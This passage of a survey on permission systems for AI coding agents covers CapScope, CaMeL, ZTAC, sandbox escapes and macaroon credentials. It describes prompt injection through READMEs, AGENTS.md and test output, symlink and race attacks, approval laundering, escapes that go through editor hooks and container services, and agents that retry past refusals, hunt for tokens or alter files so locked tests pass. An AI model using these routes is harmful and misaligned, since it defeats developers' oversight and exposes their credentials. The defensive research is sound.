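*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on operations work and prompt injection. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. The products' automatic permission checkers missed 67% to 92% of these 132. When the experimenters added the rules to the request, the miss rate fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions. In complete reruns with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

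This is good evidence for writing the rules down. But *Overeager Coding Agents* warns, about its own benchmark design, that stating the scope in a prompt tests whether an agent can match a declaration, not whether it can infer a boundary. Someone also has to think of each rule. A capability list has a safer default because the agent can reach only what someone has granted it.

### CapScope: a separate set of permissions for each agent

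CapScope, the design in Bouras and colleagues' paper, generates such a list for each task and divides it among several agents. An orchestrator delegates the work, a runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the source, and a verifier runs the tests again. The harness keeps each agent's capabilities in a separate store outside the model's context. Three rules govern these stores.

The mint rule creates authority. Before any agent reads a file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and compiles it into a policy $P$, which maps the trusted input $I_T$ to a set of capabilities. The harness adds this set to the ceiling $D_r$, the most that any agent can receive during the task:

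$$D_r^{\text{after}} = D_r^{\text{before}} \cup P(I_T).$$

The ceiling starts empty, and the harness freezes it after this step, so nothing the agents read later can raise it. A user could approve an extra capability, which would count as a new mint, but this option was off in the experiment.

The derive rule covers delegation. When agent $i$ starts a sub-agent, it requests a set of capabilities $C'$ for it, and the harness may add some that the sub-agent's role requires. The harness then installs only

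$$C'' = \{\, c' \in C' : \exists c \in D_i,\ c' \preceq c \,\},$$

where $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ is no broader than $c$. For the orchestrator, $D_i$ is the task's ceiling. For any other agent, it is that agent's own store. The orchestrator can therefore grant a write permission that it can't use itself.

The invoke rule checks each action. If an agent with store $\Sigma$ proposes tool $t$ with arguments $a$, the harness runs the call only if

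$$\exists\, (e, \varphi) \in \Sigma : \quad \mathit{eff}(t) = e \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(a),$$

where $\mathit{eff}(t)$ is the tool's effect type (read, write or execute). Otherwise, the agent receives a refusal. Since minting is the only source of authority and derivation can only narrow it, every tool call that runs traces back to a grant that the harness made before any agent saw the project's contents.

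For the shop, the ceiling might allow reading the project, writing under `src/` and running pytest. The runner would get the tests and pytest, and the patcher would get write access to `src/cart.py`. If the test output contains a planted instruction to put a new signing key in a source file, the runner may well propose that edit, but it can't make the edit because it has no write capability. A single policy for the whole task can't block the edit, because it has to let the patcher change source files and would give the runner the same permission.

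Because CapScope is a reference monitor and not an object-capability system, the agent never selects a capability, and the invoke rule accepts any match in the agent's store. Authority within that store is therefore still ambient. CapScope reduces each agent's power but doesn't make the agent harder to confuse. If the patcher reads a poisoned comment, it can become a confused deputy for any file that it may write.

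### 300 runs with planted instructions

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. It planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the `AGENTS.md` instruction file, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment or the test output. Each instruction asked for a plausible action that the repair didn't need, such as running a utility in the project. A marker on disk showed whether the action had happened. The same four agents, all running on qwen3.5-flash, were tested under four kinds of authorization, with three trials per combination.

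| Authorization | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed deny list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One task-specific policy for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The deny list barely helped because it covered familiar hazards, such as credential files and destructive commands, while the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The task-specific policy helped somewhat, and CapScope helped far more, even though the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

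All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues write that such failures can happen when a grant is broader than the subtask needs, or when injected text affects how the orchestrator describes the subtask, so the sub-agent receives the capability the attacker wanted. The ceiling limits the damage in both cases, but delegation is still a weak point.

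Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner proposed the correct fix, which it had no permission to make, and the workflow never passed the fix to the patcher. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. Agents often tried again after being refused, which probably explains part of the extra time. The median time was 208 seconds, so a few very slow runs also raised the mean.

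The reduction from 33 to 3 is large enough to take seriously, but the test covered five tiny repairs with one inexpensive model. Predicting the necessary files from their names is probably much harder for a large refactor or a dependency upgrade. CapScope also doesn't protect secrets, because its command check lets search and listing programs access paths outside an agent's read scope. Protecting the shop's deployment token would therefore require a sandbox as well. The test process would also need one, since it executes project code.

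The experiment didn't test agents that try to get around a restriction without being tricked into it. The ceiling should help there too, because the initial prediction is unlikely to include write access to `deploy/` when the request is to fix `src/cart.py`. The agent can ask for authority beyond the ceiling, but the harness won't grant it.

### Offering a tool is not authorizing every call

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents to see what they check by default. The toolkits were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The paper uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools the model can see, a much weaker idea than a capability in Hardy's sense.

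All three toolkits limit the available tools, but by default none checks whether a call is authorized given its argument values. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool's name and may check that the arguments have the right format, but an attacker's bank account number would pass that check just as the merchant's would. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

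To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reasons for each refusal. An earlier version of ScopeGate had accepted a payment amount of "not a number" because its comparison with the spending limit didn't handle that value.

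The audit shows a gap in the defaults, which a careful developer can fill. It doesn't show that finished products lack such checks, and the coding agents in this report do inspect paths and command text. But it does show that removing some tools isn't enough when one that remains accepts arguments ranging from harmless to disastrous, and a shell is an extreme case of such a tool.

Mellafe Zuvic disagrees with Bouras and colleagues about whether a model may help write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy that comes even indirectly from a model's output, since an attack that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too. In CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, the policy starts as a model's prediction. The strict rule suits a payment agent with a short list of known accounts, but a coding agent needs different files for every request, and few developers would list them by hand. CapScope's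 compromise looks reasonable as long as the predicting model sees no untrusted text, but file names can also contain untrusted text, and the experiment didn't test malicious ones.

### CaMeL: keeping track of where each value came from

CapScope separates agents from each other. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates trusted instructions from untrusted data within one agent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

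1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the parties who may read it.
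5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a team chat and send him a message. A malicious post in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never receives the post. The post could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tag would show that the address came from the chat, and a policy could block private data from being sent to it.

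CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but holding a tagged value doesn't give a program the power to do anything. The tags show which party a name came from, information that Tymshare's system lacked.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with two models on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Without policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attack-free runs with one model and 34 with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With policies, it blocked all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs with each model. The fixed plan provides most of the protection on this benchmark, partly because two-thirds of the attacks need a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

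Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, which can miss indirect influences on a value. Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs and completed 31 to 36 of 48 runs with its checks always on. It does better partly because its plan can specify in advance certain untrusted values to accept. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking payment details because they came from that file would stop the attack, but it would also block the task the user asked for.

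CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and tested five models without policies. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

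The remaining attacks all exploited delegation, as with CapScope. An orchestrator inserted untrusted text into its instructions for another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

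CaMeL is hard to apply to coding because its planner has to write a program before it sees any untrusted data. To fix a failing test, an agent usually has to read the error message before it knows which file to open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that operate a desktop computer. The planner writes branches in advance for the situations it expects, about 40 per plan compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Attackers couldn't add actions to the plan, but they could use misleading screen content to steer the agent into the wrong branch. Repairs in a large codebase might need even more branches, since an error can point to almost any file.

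Having a plan in advance does allow a check before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. A rule for the shop could be

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{deploy} \Rightarrow \text{approved}),$$

which says that at every point on every path, a deployment must have approval. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending path and the model tries to repair the plan.

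When nobody has tricked the agent, this check is probably more useful than CaMeL's tags. The tags would trace an unwanted deployment step to the developer's own request and so wouldn't block it, while the rule applies regardless of the reason for the step. But the checker only examines tool calls that appear in the plan, so a plan to run the tests would pass even if the tests deploy the shop.

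## Checking the object instead of its name

An approved plan to run the tests can deploy the shop, because the approval covers only the tool's name, while the effect depends on what the tests contain. Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many exploits against coding agents have this cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path, a command or the text of an approval, and a later step resolves that name to an object that nobody checked.

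### One file with two names

Suppose the shop's `src/settings.py` is a symbolic link to `deploy/settings.py`, so that developers' machines and the live shop share one set of settings. The developer lets the agent write anywhere under `src/` and forbids changes to `deploy/`. During an ordinary repair, the agent adds a line to `src/settings.py`. The path begins with `src/`, so a check of the path's text allows the edit. The operating system follows the link and changes the file in `deploy/`. The agent wasn't trying to get around the restriction and may not know the link exists.

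The harness can avoid this by following the link first and applying its rules to the file it finds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the same advice for the company's desktop product, Claude Cowork, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. Showing a person the wrong path doesn't help. Commey cites a July 2026 disclosure by the security company Wiz, in which six coding assistants wrote through such links while their approval dialogs showed only the link's name.

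Files and directories can also have extra names without symbolic links. By default, macOS treats `Deploy/` and `deploy/` as the same directory, so a case-sensitive rule can miss one of them. A hard link gives a file a second name, but neither name points to the other, so there is no link to follow between them.

### Races between the check and the use

Even a correctly resolved name can change its meaning a moment later. Let $\rho_t(n)$ be the object that name $n$ leads to at time $t$. A harness that checks a path at $t_1$ and opens it at $t_2$ has approved $\rho_{t_1}(n)$ and acts on $\rho_{t_2}(n)$. The check is worth something only if

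$$\rho_{t_1}(n) = \rho_{t_2}(n).$$

Programmers call a failure of this condition a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and have known about such races in file systems for decades. Coding agents make these races harder to ignore, because an agent can have the harness start a program that keeps rearranging directories while the harness handles the next request.

File descriptors solve the problem as capabilities generally do. The harness opens the file once and receives a descriptor for whatever object it reached. It examines that object and, if the rules allow the operation, reads or writes through the same descriptor. If someone renames the file or redirects the link in the meantime, the descriptor still refers to the object the harness examined. Capsicum's directory descriptors rely on this property.

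### An approved command with a different effect

Commands have no descriptor that fixes their effects in the same way. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives a harmless example. A developer approves an exact git command that commits the work in progress. The project has a hook that adds every changed file before each commit, which is a fairly common convention. When the agent later runs the approved command, the commit also includes an edit to a scratch notes file that nobody meant to commit. This happened in 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code. Wang installed the hook for the experiment, so the result shows that approving an exact command doesn't prevent the problem, but not how common the problem is in real projects.

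Wang's definition separates two ways for an approval to fail. Let $G$ be what the person granted and $c$ the call that the harness later runs. $D_G(c)$ is true if the grant covers the call. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects the call has when the machine is in state $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects that the wording of the grant allows. The approval fails if the harness runs $c$ without asking again and

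$$\neg D_G(c) \quad \text{or} \quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c).$$

A sub-agent using an approval given to another agent is a failure of the first kind, and the commit is a failure of the second. The state $\sigma$, which here includes the hook, isn't in the command's text, so comparing texts can't reveal it.

Wang also built a signed approval token that records who approved the call, which agent and session it was for, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. In a replay of 118 recorded runs, the token stopped every use of an approval by a different agent. It also stopped every use from a different session, though Wang tested this in only one set-up. The token changed the outcome in only one of the 20 commit runs, and it made no difference when an approved test command read an extra file through a project script. In those runs, the call matched the token in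 every field, and the unwanted effect came from a program that the approved command ran.

### What a command sandbox covers

A sandbox enforced by the operating system applies its rules to the file a process opens, whichever command started the process and whatever name the process used for the file. Anthropic's Claude Code has such a sandbox, which uses the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. A Python script in the sandbox has no more access than the command that launched it.

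Sandboxes also have the practical benefit of reducing permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, since most commands inside it can run without approval.

The boundary is around individual commands, though, and not around the agent. According to Anthropic, quite a lot stays outside it:

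- Claude's own file tools follow the permission rules instead. Local tool servers and the harness's hooks run with the user's full access.
- When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model reviews the request, or nobody does. An allow rule that matches the command also approves this second attempt.
- Users can list commands that always run outside, and Claude Code matches the list against the text of the command. If a listed command runs a script in the project, the agent can write that script first.
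- If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, the default is to run commands without it.

Users can turn off the second attempt and can set Claude Code to exit if the sandbox is unavailable. The second attempt matters most for an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle, because it is an official way around the boundary that requires only another approval. For users who want one boundary around everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar environment. Users need detailed documentation to learn any of this, and Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely have it.

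### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Commey's own system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the boundary around the agent and checks objects at every step. The October 2026 design assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the program running it and any code the agent writes, and may have prepared the project's files in advance.

The agent runs in a cell, a kernel sandbox. It can load its own program, read a private signing key and connect to a single socket, a local communication channel that is its only way out. It can't open network connections, start other programs or read the project's contents. Even its requests to the language model go through the socket. In the earlier graph of the shop, the first step outward from this agent would add only one object, the broker at the other end of the socket.

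The broker is a separate program that does the work on the agent's behalf. If the agent asks to edit `src/settings.py`, the link from the earlier example, the broker goes through six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** It verifies the request's signature and rejects repeats. Other programs under the same user account can also connect to the socket, so the connection alone doesn't prove who is asking.
2. **Resolve.** It follows the link to `deploy/settings.py` and notes the file's inode number, the file system's own identifier for the file.
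3. **Decide.** It applies the policy to `deploy/settings.py`. The outcome is to allow the edit, refuse it or require approval.
4. **Gate.** If the edit needs approval, a person sees the real file name and decides.
5. **Execute.** It opens the project directory and walks down the resolved path one directory at a time, refusing any link. The path should no longer contain links, so finding one means that something changed after the check. For a read, the broker also compares the inode number with the one it noted.
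6. **Record.** It adds the result to a signed log, which already contains an entry from before the edit.

ZTAC ties each approval to the requesting cell, the exact request and the resolved object. The approval works once and expires after ten minutes. For a git commit, the object includes the staged content, so the approval no longer matches if that content changes. This closes part of the gap in Wang's token. ZTAC also turns off git hooks.

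When the agent needs to run Python or git, the broker starts the program in a second sandbox, which it generates from the same policy. A running program can't stop and wait for approval, so this sandbox denies anything the broker would seek approval for. The program also can't use the network or start other programs. In the shop, the tests could read the project but not the deployment token in the home directory.

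Like CapScope, ZTAC is a reference monitor, and the agent still requests files by name. ZTAC's policy also allows access to any project file that no rule covers. The default rules protect likely credentials, git's internal data and certain configuration files, so the developer would have to add a rule for `deploy/`.

### Seventy-four scripted attacks

Commey tested the prototype on macOS against simpler designs. The "allowlist" design checks paths, commands and network hosts by name. The next adds a sandbox, modelled on those in current products, that blocks network access for commands and lets them write only to the project and a temporary directory. For each of the 74 attacks, a script checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal, for example by looking for a secret in a server's log. With no defence, every attack succeeded. The table shows how many succeeded against each design,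 with the number held for review in brackets.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker without the cell | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network requests | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
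| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| **All attacks** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12 (13)** | **2 (14)** |

The two attacks that beat the full system disguised a secret in traffic to a server that the policy allowed.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the simpler designs. Eleven attacks target signed requests and approvals, which those designs don't have, so all eleven succeed against them. Without these, 45 of the remaining 63 attacks still succeed against the allowlist with a command sandbox. Commey also wrote the attacks and the defence, used one small Python project, and approximated the products' sandboxes instead of running them. The difference between 56 and 2 successful attacks is too large for these choices to explain fully, but 2 in 74 isn't an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

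Whether the 14 attacks held for review succeed depends on the reviewer. Removing the approval stage let 18 more attacks succeed, more than removing any other defence. ZTAC makes the reviewer's job easier by showing the file that a link leads to. But a reviewer who clicks "yes" out of habit would undo much of this protection, and the experiment didn't test human reviewers. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, which is a reason for concern, although most of those prompts were presumably harmless.

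Removing individual checks on the object also let more attacks succeed. Five more succeeded when the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, and two more succeeded when approvals covered the exact request but not the object behind it. Seven more succeeded when the second sandbox confined programs to the project but no longer enforced the rules about particular files in it.

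### Ten attacks that never reach the broker

The broker alone performed as well as the full system on every type of attack except the last. In the ten attacks of that type, the agent's process acted without sending the broker a request. It read a private key from the home directory, opened its own network connection, or edited the file of approvals to approve its own commit. All ten attacks succeeded without the cell, and none succeeded with it.

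Complete mediation, one of James Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, means that no action can bypass the check. The ten attacks show why a better check can't substitute for it. The broker made the same decisions in both versions, but without the cell an attacker could bypass them. The attacker could even tamper with the broker's records, so a developer who read the log afterwards might have found nothing wrong.

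These attacks require more access than ordinary prompt injection does. In Claude Code or Codex, a misled model can only propose tool calls, and the harness process that carries them out still runs uncompromised code. An attacker must be able to run code in that process or in another process with the same access. Running the project's tests outside a sandbox is enough to provide such a process, because the tests can act without going through the harness.

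### What the agent can no longer do

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval prompts. The three that failed were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment (a project's private copy of Python and its packages), and reading a protected configuration file through Python. ZTAC completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Creating a virtual environment failed again, as did a build that starts other programs and a git commit that includes files without staging them first. The simpler designs completed all of these tasks.

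Most of the loss comes from the ban on starting further programs. The shop's test suite may work fine under the ban, but compilers and build tools start other programs all the time. Commey explains that relaxing the ban would require a guarantee that every such program ends when the request does. Otherwise, one could keep running and change files during a later check. Linux can provide this guarantee, but the prototype runs only on macOS.

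The added delay is a minor problem by comparison. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves each request's identifier to disk so that nobody can repeat the request after a restart. Starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. A person waiting for a language model wouldn't notice either delay. A large search might be slower, since one agent can read only about 200 small files per second through the broker.

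Commey ran scripted requests rather than a coding agent, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would react to the refusals. Judging by Davidovich and colleagues' results, it would probably spend extra time and money looking for another way.

### Eight flaws in a system built to avoid them

While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC and fixed them all:

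| What went wrong | How Commey fixed it |
|---|---|
| An approval covered a link's name, and the link could later lead to a different file | Tie approvals to the resolved file |
| An approval covered a commit command, and the staged content could change afterwards | Tie approvals to the state of the repository |
| The broker refused links only in the last part of a path, so a directory higher up could change before the file was opened | Open every directory on the path in turn |
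| A rule protected the files in a directory but didn't cover renaming another directory to take its place | Protect the directory itself |
| The rules distinguished upper and lower case for new files, and the file system didn't | Ignore case everywhere |
| A setting meant to disable an external program broke ordinary file comparisons | Disable the program another way |
| A file's name could become part of the second sandbox's rules | Treat the name strictly as data |
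| The broker was cautious about files with several names, but programs in the second sandbox could read them | Refuse to start programs while the project contains such files |

Seven of the eight, all but the broken file comparison, are gaps between a name and an object, the error ZTAC was designed to prevent. The author knew the problem well and had only 3,164 lines of trusted code to get right, not counting libraries. A commercial harness with path checks scattered across its tools very likely has more such gaps, particularly if nobody has searched for them this systematically. Commey reports that extending the set of attacks kept turning up new aliases, so ZTAC probably has undiscovered gaps too.

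Overlapping defences helped with at least one flaw, the third. Commey ran ten trials of each configuration, and the attack succeeded in all ten when both the careful opening of directories and the ban on further programs were missing, but never when either was in place.

The flaws are also a reason to check fewer names. Several arose because the policy was a list of file name patterns, which the broker and the second sandbox had to interpret identically. If the agent instead worked on a copy of the project without `deploy/`, the policy would not need patterns to cover every spelling, link and renamed directory that could lead to it. Commey suggests something similar for a Linux version, a view of the project that leaves out protected files. Anthropic's experience suggests using established components for such boundaries. Its virtual machines and kernel-level sandboxes held up, while a network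 proxy it had written itself failed.

### Files that trusted programs run later

Even a perfect check on every write doesn't control what other programs do with the file afterward. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding products. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) explain in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or accept as safe. Two of the products, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, are code editors with built-in agents, and they run many helper programs on the project's files.

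| Product | What the boundary trusted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python interpreter stored in the project, which the editor ran to identify it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data that the sandbox didn't recognise as git data, but the editor did | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hooks defined in a settings file in the project | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Editor tasks defined in a settings file in the project | Google lowered the severity |
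| Antigravity | Every operating-system feature that its list of blocked operations didn't mention | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI | A git command that is harmless by name but not with every option | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A container service outside the sandbox, with more power than the agent | Marked as fixed, with one advisory |

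Cohen and colleagues mark the shared container flaw as fixed and link to one security advisory for it, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also describes it as resolved. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google left the two Antigravity findings unpatched. Google considered them hard to exploit because a developer must first trust a malicious project. This requirement does make an attack harder, but developers routinely open strangers' projects, and a sandbox is supposed to help when that trust is misplaced.

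Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority describes these cases. The agent had permission to write a settings file but not to run programs outside the sandbox. The editor had permission to run programs outside the sandbox and did what the file specified, so the agent had the authority to run them too.

The basic mechanism matters even without an attacker. CircumEval's agents couldn't change the locked file, so they changed other files that affected what the tests loaded. An agent might likewise add an editor task because it seems useful, and the developer's editor would run it with the developer's authority.

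Commey's ten replays of published incidents include six of Pillar's seven findings. Of those six, the allowlist with a command sandbox stopped only the one involving the container service. ZTAC blocked four and held the other two, the editor task and the hook, for review, using rules for particular files that other tools are known to run. Where possible, these rules match the file that makes a tool treat a directory as runnable, so renaming the directory doesn't evade them. But, as is usual with blocklists, a tool that runs some other kind of file isn't covered until somebody adds a rule.

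Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote. Anthropic fixed a related problem in Claude Code. In three vulnerabilities reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, a project's settings files took effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now reads these files only after the user agrees. This protects users from a stranger's project, but not from files that an agent writes after they have agreed.

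Closing off outside services can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer reports that agents handle container-based projects correctly only outside the sandbox, because inside it they can't see the container service. Giving the agent full access to that service would restore the route that Pillar found. A narrower capability could let the agent start and stop one particular container without letting it choose which of the machine's files the container can access.

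Some handoffs can't be forbidden because they are the agent's job. The agent may edit the shop's tests, and the developer will eventually run them. If the developer runs them in an ordinary shell, the tests can read the deployment token, however carefully the broker handled the edit. Commey says the only way to judge the change is to review it. The developer could also run the tests in an environment without the token, so that a mistake in the review does less damage.

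## Credentials that can be narrowed and revoked

Keeping the deployment token out of the test environment helps only if the agent can't find another credential that lets it deploy. The developer's saved git login may be one, because it works for every repository the developer can change, and in many companies a change to the shared copy of `deploy/` starts a deployment.

Such a login looks like a capability, since a program has to present it and can't guess it. But any program running under the developer's account can open the file that stores it by name, so the login becomes ambient authority for all of them. A login in an environment variable spreads further, because a program normally passes its variables to every program it starts. If the developer sets a token for the harness, the shell, the tests and the installation scripts usually get it too. The agent Anthropic described that searched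 for other access tokens didn't have to break any protection to do so.

The Model Context Protocol, a current standard for connecting agents to tool servers, includes this arrangement. Under its *Authorization* (2026), servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from the environment.

### A proxy that keeps the secret

One remedy, which Cloudflare's bindings also use, is to keep the token in a proxy, a separate program whose files and memory the agent can't read. Suppose the agent has repaired `src/cart.py` and wants to submit the fix to the code host, the service that stores the team's shared repositories:

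1. The agent asks the proxy to submit the fix to the shop's repository.
2. The proxy checks that its short list of permitted operations includes this one, and that the repository is the shop's.
3. The proxy adds the token and sends the request to the code host.
4. The proxy returns the result without the token.

The developer can end the agent's access by switching off the proxy, as with a caretaker, and the token stays valid for other uses.

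The check in step 2 is as important as hiding the token. If a proxy adds the token to any request the agent sends, the agent can't copy the token but can still do everything the token permits. The proxy also has to keep the token out of error messages and logs, which the agent may read.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for an intermediary such as the harness to give a client limited access to a service. The intermediary can forward requests through a proxy, ask the service to issue a narrower credential, or make a narrower credential itself. The paper associates the first two with delay, overhead, less transparency and more trust in other parties. Macaroons make the third possible.

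### A macaroon for the shop

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, and the string doesn't reveal the key.

The code host has a secret key $k$. It issues the developer a macaroon that works for all of the developer's repositories, with the signature

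$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{id}).$$

Before the agent starts, the harness adds two conditions, using each signature as the key for the next:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, \text{“repository = shop”}),$$
$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, \text{“expires 14:00”}).$$

The agent receives the identifier, the two conditions as readable text, and $s_2$. The harness didn't need $k$ or any contact with the code host.

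The agent can narrow the macaroon further. For a sub-agent that only needs to read, it can add "operation = read" and compute $s_3$ from $s_2$ in the same way. But to remove the time limit, the agent would need $s_1$, which it could get only by reversing HMAC or by knowing $s_0$ or $k$. Changing "14:00" to "18:00" in the text doesn't work, because $s_2$ would no longer match. Adding a second condition, "expires 18:00", produces a valid macaroon but gains nothing, since every condition must hold. A macaroon with conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ permits at most the requests

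$$\{\,q : c_1(q) \wedge \dots \wedge c_n(q)\,\},$$

and another condition can only shrink this set.

When the agent sends a request with its macaroon, the code host must do the following:

1. Find $k$ from the identifier and recompute $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$.
2. Compare the result with the signature in the macaroon.
3. Test every condition against the request itself, using the repository that the request would change and the code host's own clock.
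4. Refuse the request if any condition is false or unfamiliar.

If the code host skipped step 3, the agent's macaroon would work for any of the developer's repositories at any time, even though its signature is genuine. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the service first collects the conditions it has found to be true and accepts only those, so any condition it doesn't recognise fails automatically. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyses the cryptography, but a proof about the signature doesn't ensure that a service tests the conditions.

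The harness also has to keep the original macaroon away from the agent. If the version with $s_0$ is still in a home directory file that the agent can read, the agent can use it instead of the narrower one.

### Conditions that another service confirms

A macaroon can also require proof from a third party. Suppose the harness wants a person to approve the fix before the code host accepts it:

1. The harness chooses a random key and encrypts it twice, once for an approval service, together with the condition "a reviewer has approved", and once for the code host, using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key. It adds both encrypted messages to the macaroon as a new condition.
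2. The agent sends the first message to the approval service, which decrypts it and asks a reviewer.
3. If the reviewer agrees, the service uses the random key to sign a second macaroon as proof. It can add conditions of its own, such as a five-minute limit.
4. The agent ties the proof to the original macaroon by hashing their signatures together, so that nobody else can reuse it with a different macaroon. It then sends both to the code host.
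5. The code host recomputes the first chain of signatures, recovers the random key, and checks the proof.

The code host needs no relationship with the approval service, though the harness has to trust that service.

Birgisson and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism for revocation. The macaroon could require a recent proof that the task is still open. When the harness closes the task, the third party stops issuing proofs, and the agent's access ends when the last one expires. The harness can therefore revoke access even if the code host has no revocation feature.

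### Biscuit: tokens that any service can verify

Only a service that knows $k$ can verify an HMAC macaroon, and anyone who knows $k$ can also create macaroons without the conditions. Biscuit tokens avoid this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs with a private key, and any service with the matching public key can verify the token but can't issue new ones. The code host and a separate build server could therefore accept the same token without sharing a secret. In *Eclipse Biscuit*, Delafargue (2024) says macaroons inspired Biscuit and reports that several organisations use it in production.

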